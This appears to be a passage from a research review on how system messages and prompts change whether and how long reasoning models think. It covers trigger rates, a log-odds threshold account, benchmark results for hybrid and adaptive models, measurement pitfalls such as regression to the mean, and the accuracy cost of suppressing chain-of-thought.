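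This could explain the bats and oranges problems. Suppose the model reasons about the oranges 99.9% of the time and about the bats 95% of the time. If a developer samples ten responses to each, there is a 59% chance that all twenty will contain reasoning, so the two questions will often look identical. A message that lowers the log-odds of reasoning by 4 would leave the oranges problem at 95% but take the bats problem down to 26%. The developer would see the message work on the bats problem and fail on the oranges problem, even though it lowered the log-odds by the same amount on both.

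One of Anthropic's tests fits this account. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to the user's message didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. If a higher effort setting lowers the threshold for thinking, the same phrase may be too weak to prevent it.

A model's tendency to reason can also vary within a conversation. When Claude uses tools, it typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after new user input. It can skip thinking in later requests that only process a tool's results, even at the highest effort levels.

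### How much the tendency varies between tasks

*AdaCoT* has the most detailed figures on how often a model reasons when reasoning is optional. On ByteDance's everyday traffic, its model reasoned in 3.18% of responses to mobile users and 12.50% of responses to PC users. The PC questions probably called for more work, since a comparison model that always reasoned averaged 1,376 tokens per response on PC traffic and 377 on mobile.

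The differences between benchmarks are much larger. The table shows trigger rates for the four versions that ByteDance trained, in the same order as before. The penalty for missing reasoning rose from version 1 to version 3, and version 4 had a lower penalty for needless reasoning.

| Benchmark | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
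| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths and physics) | 88.0% | 89.0% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 77.1% | 83.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.6% | 84.1% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| MATH (competition maths, mostly easier than AIME) | 40.9% | 52.8% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 28.0% | 27.3% | 39.6% | 58.0% |
| SWE-bench (faults in real software) | 1.6% | 44.0% | 94.2% | 79.6% |
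| SysBench (following system messages) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 15.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 20.0% |

Whether the model reasons seems to depend on the kind of work a question requires, and not simply on how likely the model is to get it wrong. The trigger rate on SimpleQA was low even though the four versions answered only about one in ten of its questions correctly. The model that always reasoned did hardly better. SimpleQA tests recall, which ByteDance's labelling criteria treated as not needing thought.

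Within one kind of task, harder questions lead to more reasoning. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* reports that a later adaptive model reasoned on 37% of the questions in MMLU and 70% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, its harder successor.

The four versions also provide a rough test of the threshold account. If the penalties had only moved one threshold, every question's log-odds should have shifted by the same amount. Between versions 1 and 3, the log-odds of the average trigger rate rose by 6.9 on SWE-bench but by 0.8 on MATH. These averages may not reflect the shift on individual questions, though, because if MATH problems have widely differing tendencies, a large shift might carry only a few of them past the threshold.

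Between versions 3 and 4, the trigger rate fell by 15 points on SWE-bench and 23 on SysBench, but rose by 4 on GPQA and 18 on MMLU-Pro. Moving a single threshold can't explain both the falls and the rises, because it would push every question in the same direction.

Something else must have changed, but ByteDance trained each version separately, which may have altered the tendencies as well as the threshold. A system message doesn't change the model's weights. These results therefore show that pressure on reasoning can affect tasks unevenly, but not that system messages have this effect.

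### Messages and questions that change the pressure

The wording of a question can work against a system message meant to suppress reasoning. If a user asks for full working, that request conflicts with the developer's instruction to be brief, whereas the same problem without the request creates no such conflict. Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen3's no-think mode included a step-by-step request of this kind.

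A message can also contain a condition. Anthropic's suggested message tells Claude to respond directly "when in doubt". Taken literally, this applies only when the model is unsure whether to think, so it should strongly affect a question with a trigger rate of 50% and have no effect on one with a rate of 99%. A uniform shift of 2 would produce almost the same pattern, with falls of 38 points and 6 points, so this message would be a poor choice for an experiment to separate the two explanations.

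Other messages specify which questions an instruction applies to. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the system messages for Claude's website and phone apps. According to the message for Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated 24 February 2025, Claude "thinks step by step before answering the person" when asked to count words, letters or characters. It is to number each item and answer only after finishing the count.

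The same message also tells Claude to give the shortest answer it can. The counting rule calls for written steps on a question such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", but the request for brevity discourages them on most other questions. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

Small changes to the condition for step-by-step reasoning can change which questions it covers. The November 2024 system message for Claude Sonnet 3.5 included a general instruction to think step by step about maths problems, logic problems and others that benefit from systematic thinking. The February message for Sonnet 3.7 has only specific instructions for counting and for classic puzzles.

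The older message also called for explicit counting only when the number of items was small. For a large amount of text, Claude was to tell the user that it could give an approximate count but would have to copy out each item to avoid errors. Two questions about counting letters could therefore call for different behavior under the same rule. Anthropic doesn't report how often the models followed either message.

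Whether such a rule has any effect also depends on what the model would do without it. According to the blog post *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025), the system message for Claude 4 no longer contained the counting rule, but the model still wasn't fooled by the "strawberry" question. The post concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the behavior into the model's training. It doesn't report whether the model wrote out a count. If it did so reliably, restoring the rule would have changed almost nothing.

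### Leaving the decision to the model

Some messages give a separate instruction for each level of difficulty and leave the model to judge how difficult a question is. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such message on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model from Alibaba. The instructions were to keep the thinking block empty or very brief for simple problems, note only key observations for medium ones, and reason thoroughly about complex ones. The table compares the model's average response length under this message, including the thinking, with its average length in ordinary thinking mode.

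| Benchmark | Thinking mode, in tokens | With the message, in tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 9,100 | 6,500 | −29% |
| AIME 2025 | 23,100 | 20,200 | −13% |
| GPQA | 15,900 | 12,200 | −23% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16,100 | 11,700 | −27% |
| Codeforces | 17,600 | 11,200 | −36% |

The message had a proportionally larger effect on the easier of the two maths benchmarks, as its wording would suggest. But the largest reduction came on Codeforces, a set of competition programming problems, so difficulty doesn't explain all the results. The programming prompts also asked for only the solution code, which may have discouraged explanation in the answer.

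Ning and colleagues also asked the model, in the user's message, to decide whether the problem needed deep thinking or a direct answer, so their results combine the effects of two instructions. They don't report how often the thinking block was empty, so the shorter responses could come from skipping the reasoning on some questions or from shortening it on all of them.

Another experiment suggests that the model can sort questions roughly by difficulty. Ning and colleagues asked the model to choose a mode for each problem, then ran it in that mode. It chose the no-thinking mode for about 60% of MATH500 problems but mostly chose full reasoning for the harder benchmarks.

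Smaller models may not be able to make good use of a message that describes levels of difficulty. With Qwen3.5-2B, a message describing three levels raised the average response length from 26,600 tokens to 29,200.

In another case, described in *Think or Not?* (2025), a prompt told a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to skip the reasoning if a question was simple enough. The model almost never did. In all of training and testing, it skipped the reasoning in only two responses on GeoQA, a set of geometry questions, and in none on AITZ, a set of tasks on phone screens.

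The researchers attribute this to the model's habit, learned in earlier training, of reasoning at length and in detail to be safe. The result is also consistent with the threshold account. If the model wrote a chain of thought in 99.999% of responses at baseline, a message that lowered the log-odds by 2 would make it skip the chain of thought in about one response in 14,000. Alternatively, the model might have ignored the condition.

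A prompt doesn't need to mention difficulty, or set any other condition, to make a model reason only some of the time. *Learning When to Think* (2025), which produced AutoThink, placed a single ellipsis after the marker that opens the thinking block. Models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 then sometimes closed the block at once and sometimes only after a full derivation. The ellipsis may simply have moved the models from almost always reasoning to a point where reasoning and skipping it were both likely.

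### Reasoning that resumes after an instruction to stop

After a prompt has told them to stop reasoning, models also start again more often on some questions than on others. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When to Continue Thinking*, using small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ended each prompt with a sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Unlike a system message, this sentence reads as the start of the model's own reply, like the empty thinking block in Qwen3's no-think mode.

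The models sometimes kept reasoning anyway. The table shows how often, along with the 1.5-billion-parameter model's usual accuracy as a guide to how hard each benchmark is.

| Benchmark | Responses that resumed reasoning | Accuracy with normal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.6% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.7% | 42.0% |
| AMC 2023 (a competition easier than AIME) | 22.2% | 62.2% |
| MATH500 | 9.4% | 84.9% |

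The models resumed most often on the hardest benchmark and least often on the easiest, and the researchers describe the correlation with difficulty as strong. But the correlation is based on only four averages, and the models resumed more often on the easier of the two middle benchmarks than on the harder one. More than half of the AIME responses didn't resume at all, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models often reasoned too little about difficult questions when they had only one attempt.

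The models also resumed reasoning unnecessarily. In one example, the model was asked a multiple-choice question about what shape the equation z = c describes in cylindrical coordinates. It correctly answered that the shape was a plane. It then wrote "Wait, I need to recalibrate my approach", worked through the problem again and chose the same option.

The 9.4% for MATH500 is far below the 92% or more that Wang and colleagues found for Qwen3 on the same benchmark, probably largely because the two groups counted different things. Wang and colleagues' judge looked for any reasoning in the visible answer. Zhang and colleagues describe resumed reasoning as the model reflecting on its work, with phrases such as "wait" or "try another method". A plain worked solution would probably count only under the broader definition. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore show how often a model returned to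 its long style of reasoning, rather than how often it wrote any steps.

How consistently a model trained by imitation obeys an instruction to reason less evidently depends on the questions. The models that resumed reasoning in 43% of AIME responses were trained this way. Yet *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which such models consistently followed instructions to be brief, while models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when told to skip to the answer.

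Training can make the difference between questions far larger. Zhang and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning with the same kind of sentence at the end of every prompt. A correct answer earned a reward, and a long response reduced it, but only once the model was answering accurately enough:

R = C − αO

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. O measures how much longer the response is than the shortest correct one in its group of sampled responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight α is zero until the group's accuracy reaches a set level. Long responses therefore reduce the model's reward only on problems it reliably solves.

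After training, the 7-billion-parameter model resumed reasoning in 81.5% of its responses to AIME problems but only 0.3% of its responses to the much easier GSM8K problems. The smaller model had similar rates, 80.6% and 2.6%. The same sentence announcing the end of thinking almost always stopped the reasoning on the easy problems but usually failed to on the hard ones, because training had rewarded the models for treating easy and hard problems differently.

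### How to separate the two explanations

The clearest test would compare questions that have the same baseline. Suppose the model reasons about two questions 60% of the time without a system message, and a message that suppresses reasoning lowers the rate on the first to 17%, a shift of about 2 in log-odds. If the message only moves a threshold, it should lower the rate on the second to 17% as well. If the rate on the second falls only to 55%, the message must have a weaker effect on that question.

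With more questions, a researcher could calculate the change in log-odds for each one. Under the threshold account, the changes should be equal apart from sampling noise. If the pressure differs between questions, the changes should vary by more than that noise, and features of the questions should help predict them. Possible predictors include whether the user asks for working, whether the system message names that type of question, and how long the model would otherwise reason.

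Questions with baselines near 0 or 100% are of little use for this purpose. The standard error of an estimated change in log-odds, with n responses per condition, is roughly

SE = √[1 / (n p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1 / (n p₀(1 − p₀))]

where p₁ and p₀ are again the trigger rates with and without the message. For a question that goes from 50% to 12%, 100 responses in each condition give a standard error of about 0.37, which is small enough to detect a shift of 2. For one that goes from 99% to 93%, the standard error is about 1.1, although the shift is the same. Reducing it to 0.37 would take roughly 860 responses per condition. If a model reasons in every response, the log-odds can't be estimated at all without further assumptions.

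If the first token in the thinking block determines whether an open model reasons, researchers can read that token's probability directly, once per question and system message, instead of estimating it from samples. They could then tell a baseline of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. This method would miss reasoning that moved into the visible answer, so they would still need to check some full responses.

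Researchers could test the causes more directly by rewording a question without changing the problem. They could ask a model to count either the letters in a word or colored beads arranged in the same pattern, with and without a rule like the one in Claude Sonnet 3.7's message. If the baselines were similar and the rule raised the trigger rate much more for the letters than for the beads, the difference would come from the class of question that the rule names.

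No published study seems to have varied the system message and reported trigger rates for each question. *HRBench* comes close in its choice of messages, but reports average lengths for whole benchmarks. The *DynamicMind* experiments had nearly the right design, repeating each training question with three system messages, but Li and colleagues didn't publish results for individual questions.

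## Does the effect depend on how long the reasoning would otherwise be?

The bats and oranges problems need only a few lines of reasoning, but a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens about a competition problem. A suppressing message might have little effect on such long reasoning, because models reason at length mainly about questions that need it. But it could also shorten long reasoning the most, because there is more checking and repetition that the model can drop.

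In the published results, long reasoning often loses more tokens than short reasoning but a smaller share of its length. It seldom disappears. There are exceptions, and harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so it isn't clear that length itself causes the difference.

### Reasons to expect each result

The first prediction assumes that long reasoning is a sign of a hard question, which is true on average. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' accuracy on each problem with the number of tokens they wrote. On all the datasets, both reasoning and non-reasoning models wrote more about the problems they got wrong more often.

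The length of a single response is a much poorer guide to how much reasoning a question requires. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that harder questions took more thinking, but among responses to the same question, the correct ones were typically shorter. Huang and colleagues saw this on one easy programming problem from HumanEval, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 850 tokens when it succeeded and 2,037 when it failed. The extra tokens can't reflect what the problem required, since it was the same problem each time.

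Some very long reasoning isn't useful. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 3,298 responses reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and at least 86% of those were stuck in a loop.

The second prediction assumes that models could drop much of what they write. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested this on chains of thought that had led to correct answers. They cut each chain after its first step and made the model answer, then after its second step, and so on until the answer was correct. They counted the later steps as redundant. Across four reasoning models and two sets of maths problems, 61% to 93% of the steps were redundant.

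The results for DeepSeek-R1 support both predictions. On GSM8K, it wrote 12 steps on average and needed 2.7 of them. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it wrote 21.3 and needed 7.7. The harder problems had more redundant steps (13.6 against 9.3), but a smaller share of their steps was redundant (69% against 78%). Within MATH-500, the redundant share for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also fell with difficulty, from 73% at the easiest of five levels to 46% at the hardest.

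These shares may be somewhat too high, because each cut gives the model another chance to guess the right answer. They also measure how much reasoning a model could leave out rather than how much it leaves out when asked. Zhai and colleagues found that more than 90% of QwQ-32B's steps on maths problems were redundant, but when Huang and colleagues asked the same model to reason concisely about programming problems, its reasoning became only 5% to 8% shorter.

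Training can remove more steps. *ExpThink* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, cut the average number of steps from 218 to 81. The reduction was smaller on AIME than on Minerva, another set of problems, which *ExpThink* attributes to AIME problems needing longer derivations.

### Tokens, percentages and complete absence

Which prediction looks right can depend on how the effect is measured. The table shows three hypothetical system messages and two questions, one with 500 tokens of reasoning at baseline and one with 5,000. Each cell gives the figure for the 500-token question first.

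| What the message does | Tokens removed | Share removed | Replies with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens all reasoning by a fifth | 100 and 1,000 | 20% and 20% | 0% and 0% |
| Removes a final check of 300 tokens | 300 and 300 | 60% and 6% | 0% and 0% |
| Stops the reasoning in 80% of replies to the first question and 20% of replies to the second | 400 and 1,000 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |

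The third message has a larger effect on long reasoning than on short reasoning when the effect is measured in tokens, but a smaller one when it is measured in percentages or by counting replies with no reasoning.

The same disagreement appears in Huang and colleagues' test of their conciseness message with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four tasks whose reasoning differed greatly in length.

| Task | Tokens without the message | Tokens with it | Tokens removed | Share removed |
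|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether code matches a search query | 472 | 398 | 74 | 16% |
| Solving maths problems in Python | 1,456 | 1,236 | 220 | 15% |
| Finding defects in code | 1,836 | 1,198 | 638 | 35% |
| Writing programs (APPS) | 10,953 | 10,555 | 398 | 4% |

APPS had by far the longest reasoning. It lost the smallest share of its tokens but the second-largest number. Defect detection lost the most by both measures, although its reasoning was only slightly longer than the reasoning for the maths problems, so something other than length must also matter.

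The 4% for APPS may be too low because of the token limit. If the message shortened a response from 25,000 tokens to 17,000, both versions would stop at the limit and appear equally long. Huang and colleagues don't say how many APPS responses hit the limit. On LiveCodeBench, where the same model's reasoning was about as long, 53% of responses hit it.

Turning thinking off in a hybrid model has a much larger effect than asking the model to be concise. Wang and colleagues measured the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses with thinking on and off, and the table adds the share of the length that remained with thinking off. The last column comes from their judge model's verdicts on a separate run.

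| Benchmark | Think mode, in tokens | No-think mode, in tokens | Tokens removed | Share remaining | Responses with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,384 | 958 | 3,426 | 22% | at most 8% |
| GPQA | 7,451 | 1,365 | 6,086 | 18% | at most 4% |
| AIME 2024 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 7,333 | 36% | at most 2% |

The longest responses lost the most tokens, consistent with the second prediction. But the share of tokens remaining didn't follow length. AIME had the longest responses and kept the largest share, while GPQA, whose responses were of intermediate length, kept the smallest. The separate run also included Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and the order of the shares was the same for all three models, though GPQA and MATH500 were almost level for the smallest model. The differences in the last column are only a few points, too small to rank the benchmarks confidently.

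These lengths include the final answer, which the model has to write in either mode. This makes the switch look weaker on questions with short reasoning. If the answer takes 500 tokens and the switch removes 90% of the reasoning, 40% of the response remains when the reasoning was 1,000 tokens long, but only 14% when it was 10,000. This bias can't explain why AIME kept the largest share, because it makes the share smaller when the reasoning is long.

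Huang and colleagues ran the same model on programming problems. Its responses in no-think mode were 7% as long as in think mode on HumanEval (249 tokens versus 3,701), 2% as long on MBPP-Sanitized (78 versus 3,712) and 23% as long on LiveCodeBench (2,162 versus 9,384). The longest responses again kept the largest share of their length. But MATH500 responses kept three times the share that HumanEval responses did, even though the two were fairly similar in length in think mode. The prompts may explain part of this difference, because Huang and colleagues asked for a program and removed any request to reason.

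Lei and colleagues provide better evidence about whether reasoning disappears completely. Their strict request for the answer alone was "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The table shows how often their judge found a step of inference without and with this request.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
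| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

With thinking on, the models wrote much more before answering open-ended questions than before answering yes-or-no questions. So the question type with the longest reasoning was also the one where the models most often reasoned despite the instruction, which matches the first prediction.

Even here, the size of the effect depends on the measure. The sentence removed 98% of the remaining reasoning on yes-or-no questions and 38% on open-ended ones. In percentage points, its effect was about the same on multiple-choice questions (40) and open-ended ones (38). In log-odds, the scale that suits the threshold account, the average rate fell most on open-ended questions, even though reasoning remained most common there. It fell by 5.3 on those questions, 3.8 on yes-or-no questions and 2.7 on multiple-choice questions.

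### Length, difficulty and format

Open-ended questions differ from yes-or-no questions in more than the length of the reasoning. To isolate the effect of format, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two ways. One version proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and the other gave no options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote at least one step of inference in 37% of its responses to the yes-or-no version, 87% to the multiple-choice version and 90% to the open-ended version. The underlying problems were the same, so the format alone can have a large effect.

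As with ByteDance's adaptive model, the kind of work a question requires can matter more than its difficulty. On MMLU, where every question has four options, Qwen3-32B got 91% of the science and maths questions right and 72% of the humanities questions. With thinking off, it still reasoned visibly in 60% of its science and maths responses but only 4% of its humanities responses. It reasoned more often on the questions it found easier, probably because many of them required a calculation.

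OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes CoT-Control (2026), which tested whether 13 reasoning models follow instructions about how to word their reasoning. Each of the 14,076 tasks combined a benchmark question with a rule, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The models' scores for following the rules ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. They obeyed less often when the questions were harder and when they reasoned for longer.

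This result is consistent with the first prediction but doesn't test it directly, because CoT-Control measures whether models follow rules about the wording of their reasoning, not whether they reason. A model that wrote 10,000 tokens in lowercase would pass the lowercase test. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to break a rule, so obedience can fall with length even if the model is equally likely to obey in every sentence. If that likelihood is 98%, independently for each sentence, the model gets through 20 sentences without a mistake 67% of the time and through 200 sentences only 2% of the time. An instruction not to reason is different, because a model can often follow it by making a single choice at the start of the reply.

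*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) also reports that models trained to reason at length often follow instructions less well, especially as their responses get longer.

Kwon and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty. They used questions from five sources, ranging from school maths to AIME. For each of six models, they calculated the correlation between its accuracy on a source and how often its reasoning followed their rules there. All six correlations were positive, averaging 0.78, so the models followed the rules less often on harder sources. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning, the correlation stayed at 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b but fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

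Kwon and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters even after adjusting for length. But with only five sources, an adjusted correlation has to exceed about 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and only gpt-oss-20b's does. For the other models, length might account for all of the relationship or none of it.

The pattern also differs between models. *Your thoughts tell who you are* describes a test that told models to begin their thinking with a set sentence. Magistral-Small obeyed more often on programming questions than on maths questions, and the reverse was true for Qwen3-8B.

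A cleaner experiment would vary the length of the reasoning and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, adding up 40 single-digit numbers takes more steps than adding up ten, but no step is much harder and the format is identical. A researcher could give a model many lists of each length, with and without a suppressing message, and compare the trigger rates. The longer lists would still offer more chances for error, so a model might have learned to treat them as harder. None of the studies above included such a test.

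### Questions that only seem to have long reasoning

If a developer picks the questions with the longest reasoning from a large test set and measures how much a message shortens it, a message that does nothing can appear to have a large effect.

Imagine a set of questions on which a model's reasoning always averages 1,000 tokens, but individual responses vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300. The developer takes one baseline response per question and selects the questions where it exceeded 1,300 tokens. About 16% of the questions will pass that test by chance. In a bell curve, values more than one standard deviation above the average are about 1.525 standard deviations above it on average, so the selected responses will average

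1,000 + 1.525 × 300 ≈ 1,460 tokens

The developer then adds the useless message and runs the selected questions again. The new responses average 1,000 tokens, so the reasoning seems to have shrunk by about 460 tokens, or 31%. Questions selected for baseline responses under 700 tokens would seem to gain about 460. Together, these results would seem to strongly support the prediction that long reasoning shrinks most.

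Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It's less severe when the questions really do differ in length, or when the developer averages several baseline responses. Let w be the standard deviation among responses to the same question, b the standard deviation among the questions' true averages, and n the number of baseline responses per question. If a question's measured baseline is above the overall average, the share of that excess that will tend to vanish without any help from the message is

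s = (w² / n) / (b² + w² / n)

In the example, b is zero, so all of the excess disappears. If b and w are both 300 tokens, half of the excess disappears with one baseline response, 9% with ten and 1% with 100.

The size of w is therefore worth measuring. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the average distance of the lengths of a question's correct responses from their mean, divided by that mean. In the example it would be about 0.24. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) collected ten responses to each question to separate differences within a question from differences between questions. Repeated runs also matter when comparing models and reasoning strategies. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each one 30 times and found that the results overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse their ranking.

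A developer can avoid this false effect by choosing the questions with one set of responses and measuring the effect with another. For example, they could take 20 baseline responses per question, use the first ten to sort the questions by response length, and compare only the other ten with the responses with the message. In the example above, the fresh baseline responses would average 1,000 tokens, the same as the responses with the message, so the false effect would disappear. Some questions would still end up in the wrong group, which can hide part of a real difference between the groups but can't create a false one.

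The benchmark comparisons above avoid this trap because the groups existed before anyone measured the lengths.

### When the reasoning is only a sentence long

When reasoning is very short, it can be hard to say whether there was any to suppress. Lei and colleagues' judge counts calculating, comparing, eliminating an option or applying a rule as reasoning, even if it takes only a few words and is wrong. It doesn't count restating the question, stating a relevant fact or making an unsupported claim about the answer.

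Consider two replies to the bats problem:

- "The colony doubles every day. The cave was half full on day 59."
- "The colony doubles every day, so the cave was half full one day before the end, on day 59."

The first reply repeats a fact from the question and states the answer. The second connects the fact to the answer, so it should count as reasoning under this rubric. If a suppressing message changed every reply of the second kind to the first, the trigger rate would fall from 100% to zero, but the token count would change by only a few tokens.

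Almost any test would count a 5,000-token chain of thought as step-by-step reasoning, so the choice of test mainly affects results for questions with the shortest reasoning. According to the first prediction, these are also the questions that a system message affects most.

Judges can disagree about such cases even with the same rubric. In a sample of yes-or-no questions with thinking off, GPT-5.5 and the human annotators, on average, found reasoning in 4% of the replies, while Claude Opus 4.8 found none. In the matching sample of multiple-choice questions, both models found it in 29.6%. The 4% may have been a single reply, so the disagreement hardly affects Lei and colleagues' results. But in a study where the baseline is only 5%, a judge that misses such replies would find no effect.

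Percentages are also less informative when the reasoning is this short. A cut from 12 tokens to six is the same percentage as a cut from 10,000 to 5,000, but the smaller cut may only mean that the model left out "The answer is". A developer can guard against this by separately counting replies with no reasoning, one step and more than one step, then checking whether the message still seems to affect short reasoning more when single-step replies are counted as having no reasoning.

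## What is gained or lost when an instruction removes or adds reasoning?

A system message that stops a model from reasoning saves time and money, but it can make the answers worse. Without written steps, models lose a lot of accuracy on problems that need several steps of calculation or deduction, but usually little on questions about facts or common sense. On some questions, more reasoning lowers accuracy.

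### Early gains in maths and logic

By 2024, many researchers expected a chain of thought to help with almost any kind of reasoning. To check this, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all.

Chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

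Their own tests of 14 models showed a similar pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, but by little or nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. ByteDance's adaptive model had learned a similar division and seldom reasoned about short factual questions.

MMLU mixes many kinds of questions, so Sprague and colleagues split them with a crude test of whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Those with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. A developer can't fully apply this test in advance, because the equals sign may appear only in the response. For questions without maths, the researchers found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

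They also looked at which part of the work needs the written steps. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then solve the plan by answering at once, by working through it in writing, or by passing it to software. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. Most of it came from working through the steps, which the software usually did better than the model. An instruction to answer directly may therefore do less harm if the model can still pass its calculations to a program.

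### Asking for steps from models that already write them

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions:

- "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- "Think step by step."
- No instruction, and no rule about the format of the answer.

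The paper describes the third condition as adding no suffix to the question, so the other two instructions evidently came after the question in the user's text, not in a system message.

In the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised average accuracy by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared with the direct instruction. It also made replies take 35% to 600% longer.

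However, the answers became less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose, but the share of questions it got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points. This can happen when a model becomes slightly less reliable on easy questions. If its accuracy on a question drops from 100% to 97%, the average barely changes, but the chance of getting that question right all 25 times falls to 47%.

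In the third condition, which gave no instruction, most of the models wrote some reasoning anyway, and asking them for steps made little difference. The gain over the direct instruction therefore largely reflects the harm done by telling a model not to reason. A developer whose model already writes out its steps is unlikely to gain 13.5 points from a system message that asks for reasoning, but could lose about that much from one that suppresses it.

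The other three models had built-in reasoning. Asking them for steps raised accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies took 20% to 80% longer. These models probably reasoned before answering under both instructions, so the small differences in accuracy reflect the effect of the extra request, not of reasoning itself.

### A minimum length for each question

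An instruction can also shorten the reasoning without removing it. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, propose that each question has a "token complexity", the smallest number of tokens with which a given model can solve it. If t is the length of a response to question i, and τᵢ is the question's token complexity for that model, the hypothesis is

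response is correct if t ≥ τᵢ, and wrong if t < τᵢ

An instruction affects accuracy only through the length of the response it produces. To test this, the researchers gave five models 31 instructions, including limits on words or steps, a ban on spaces and a request to respond in Chinese. The table shows accuracy and average response length for five of these instructions on the maths questions in MMLU-Pro.

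| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens | 43%, 20 tokens |
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens | 77%, 443 tokens |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens | 63%, 304 tokens |
| Use only bullet points | 75%, 185 tokens | 76%, 167 tokens | 70%, 194 tokens |

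GPT-4o and Claude could drop more than half of their tokens and lose only a few points, but lost more than 30 points when they gave only the answer.

The hypothesis also explains how a message can make some answers wrong without affecting others. Suppose a message shortens every response from 300 tokens to 150. A question that needs 50 tokens still gets a correct answer, and one that needs 400 gets a wrong answer either way. Only questions that need between 150 and 300 tokens change from right to wrong.

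For each question and model, Lee and colleagues chose the token threshold that best separated correct responses from wrong ones. On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, which correctly sorted the responses to all but two of the 31 instructions. Across all models and three sets of maths questions, the thresholds correctly sorted between 89.8% and 97.4% of responses.

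That fit is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model solves a question under 25 of the 31 instructions, a threshold of zero classifies 81% of the responses correctly, whether or not length matters. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same responses they scored it on. Llama's results show that content matters too, since the model did better with 194 tokens of bullet points than with 304 tokens of numbers and equations.

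If the thresholds are roughly right, though, these instructions waste a lot of tokens. GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens on MATH-500 when asked to think step by step and 505 when asked to be concise. Lee and colleagues estimate that it would have averaged 172 if it had used only as many as each question needed.

### Shorter reasoning from a system message

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B in thinking mode on GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. They put their instructions at the end of the system message, where a developer would put them.

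One message gave the model a token limit and told it to use a suitable strategy and stop reasoning once it had enough evidence. It shortened the median chain of thought by 12% to 17%, almost regardless of the limit. On GPQA, the median was 3,741 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384, compared with 4,487 without the message. Only 1.9% of responses stayed within the 512-token limit.

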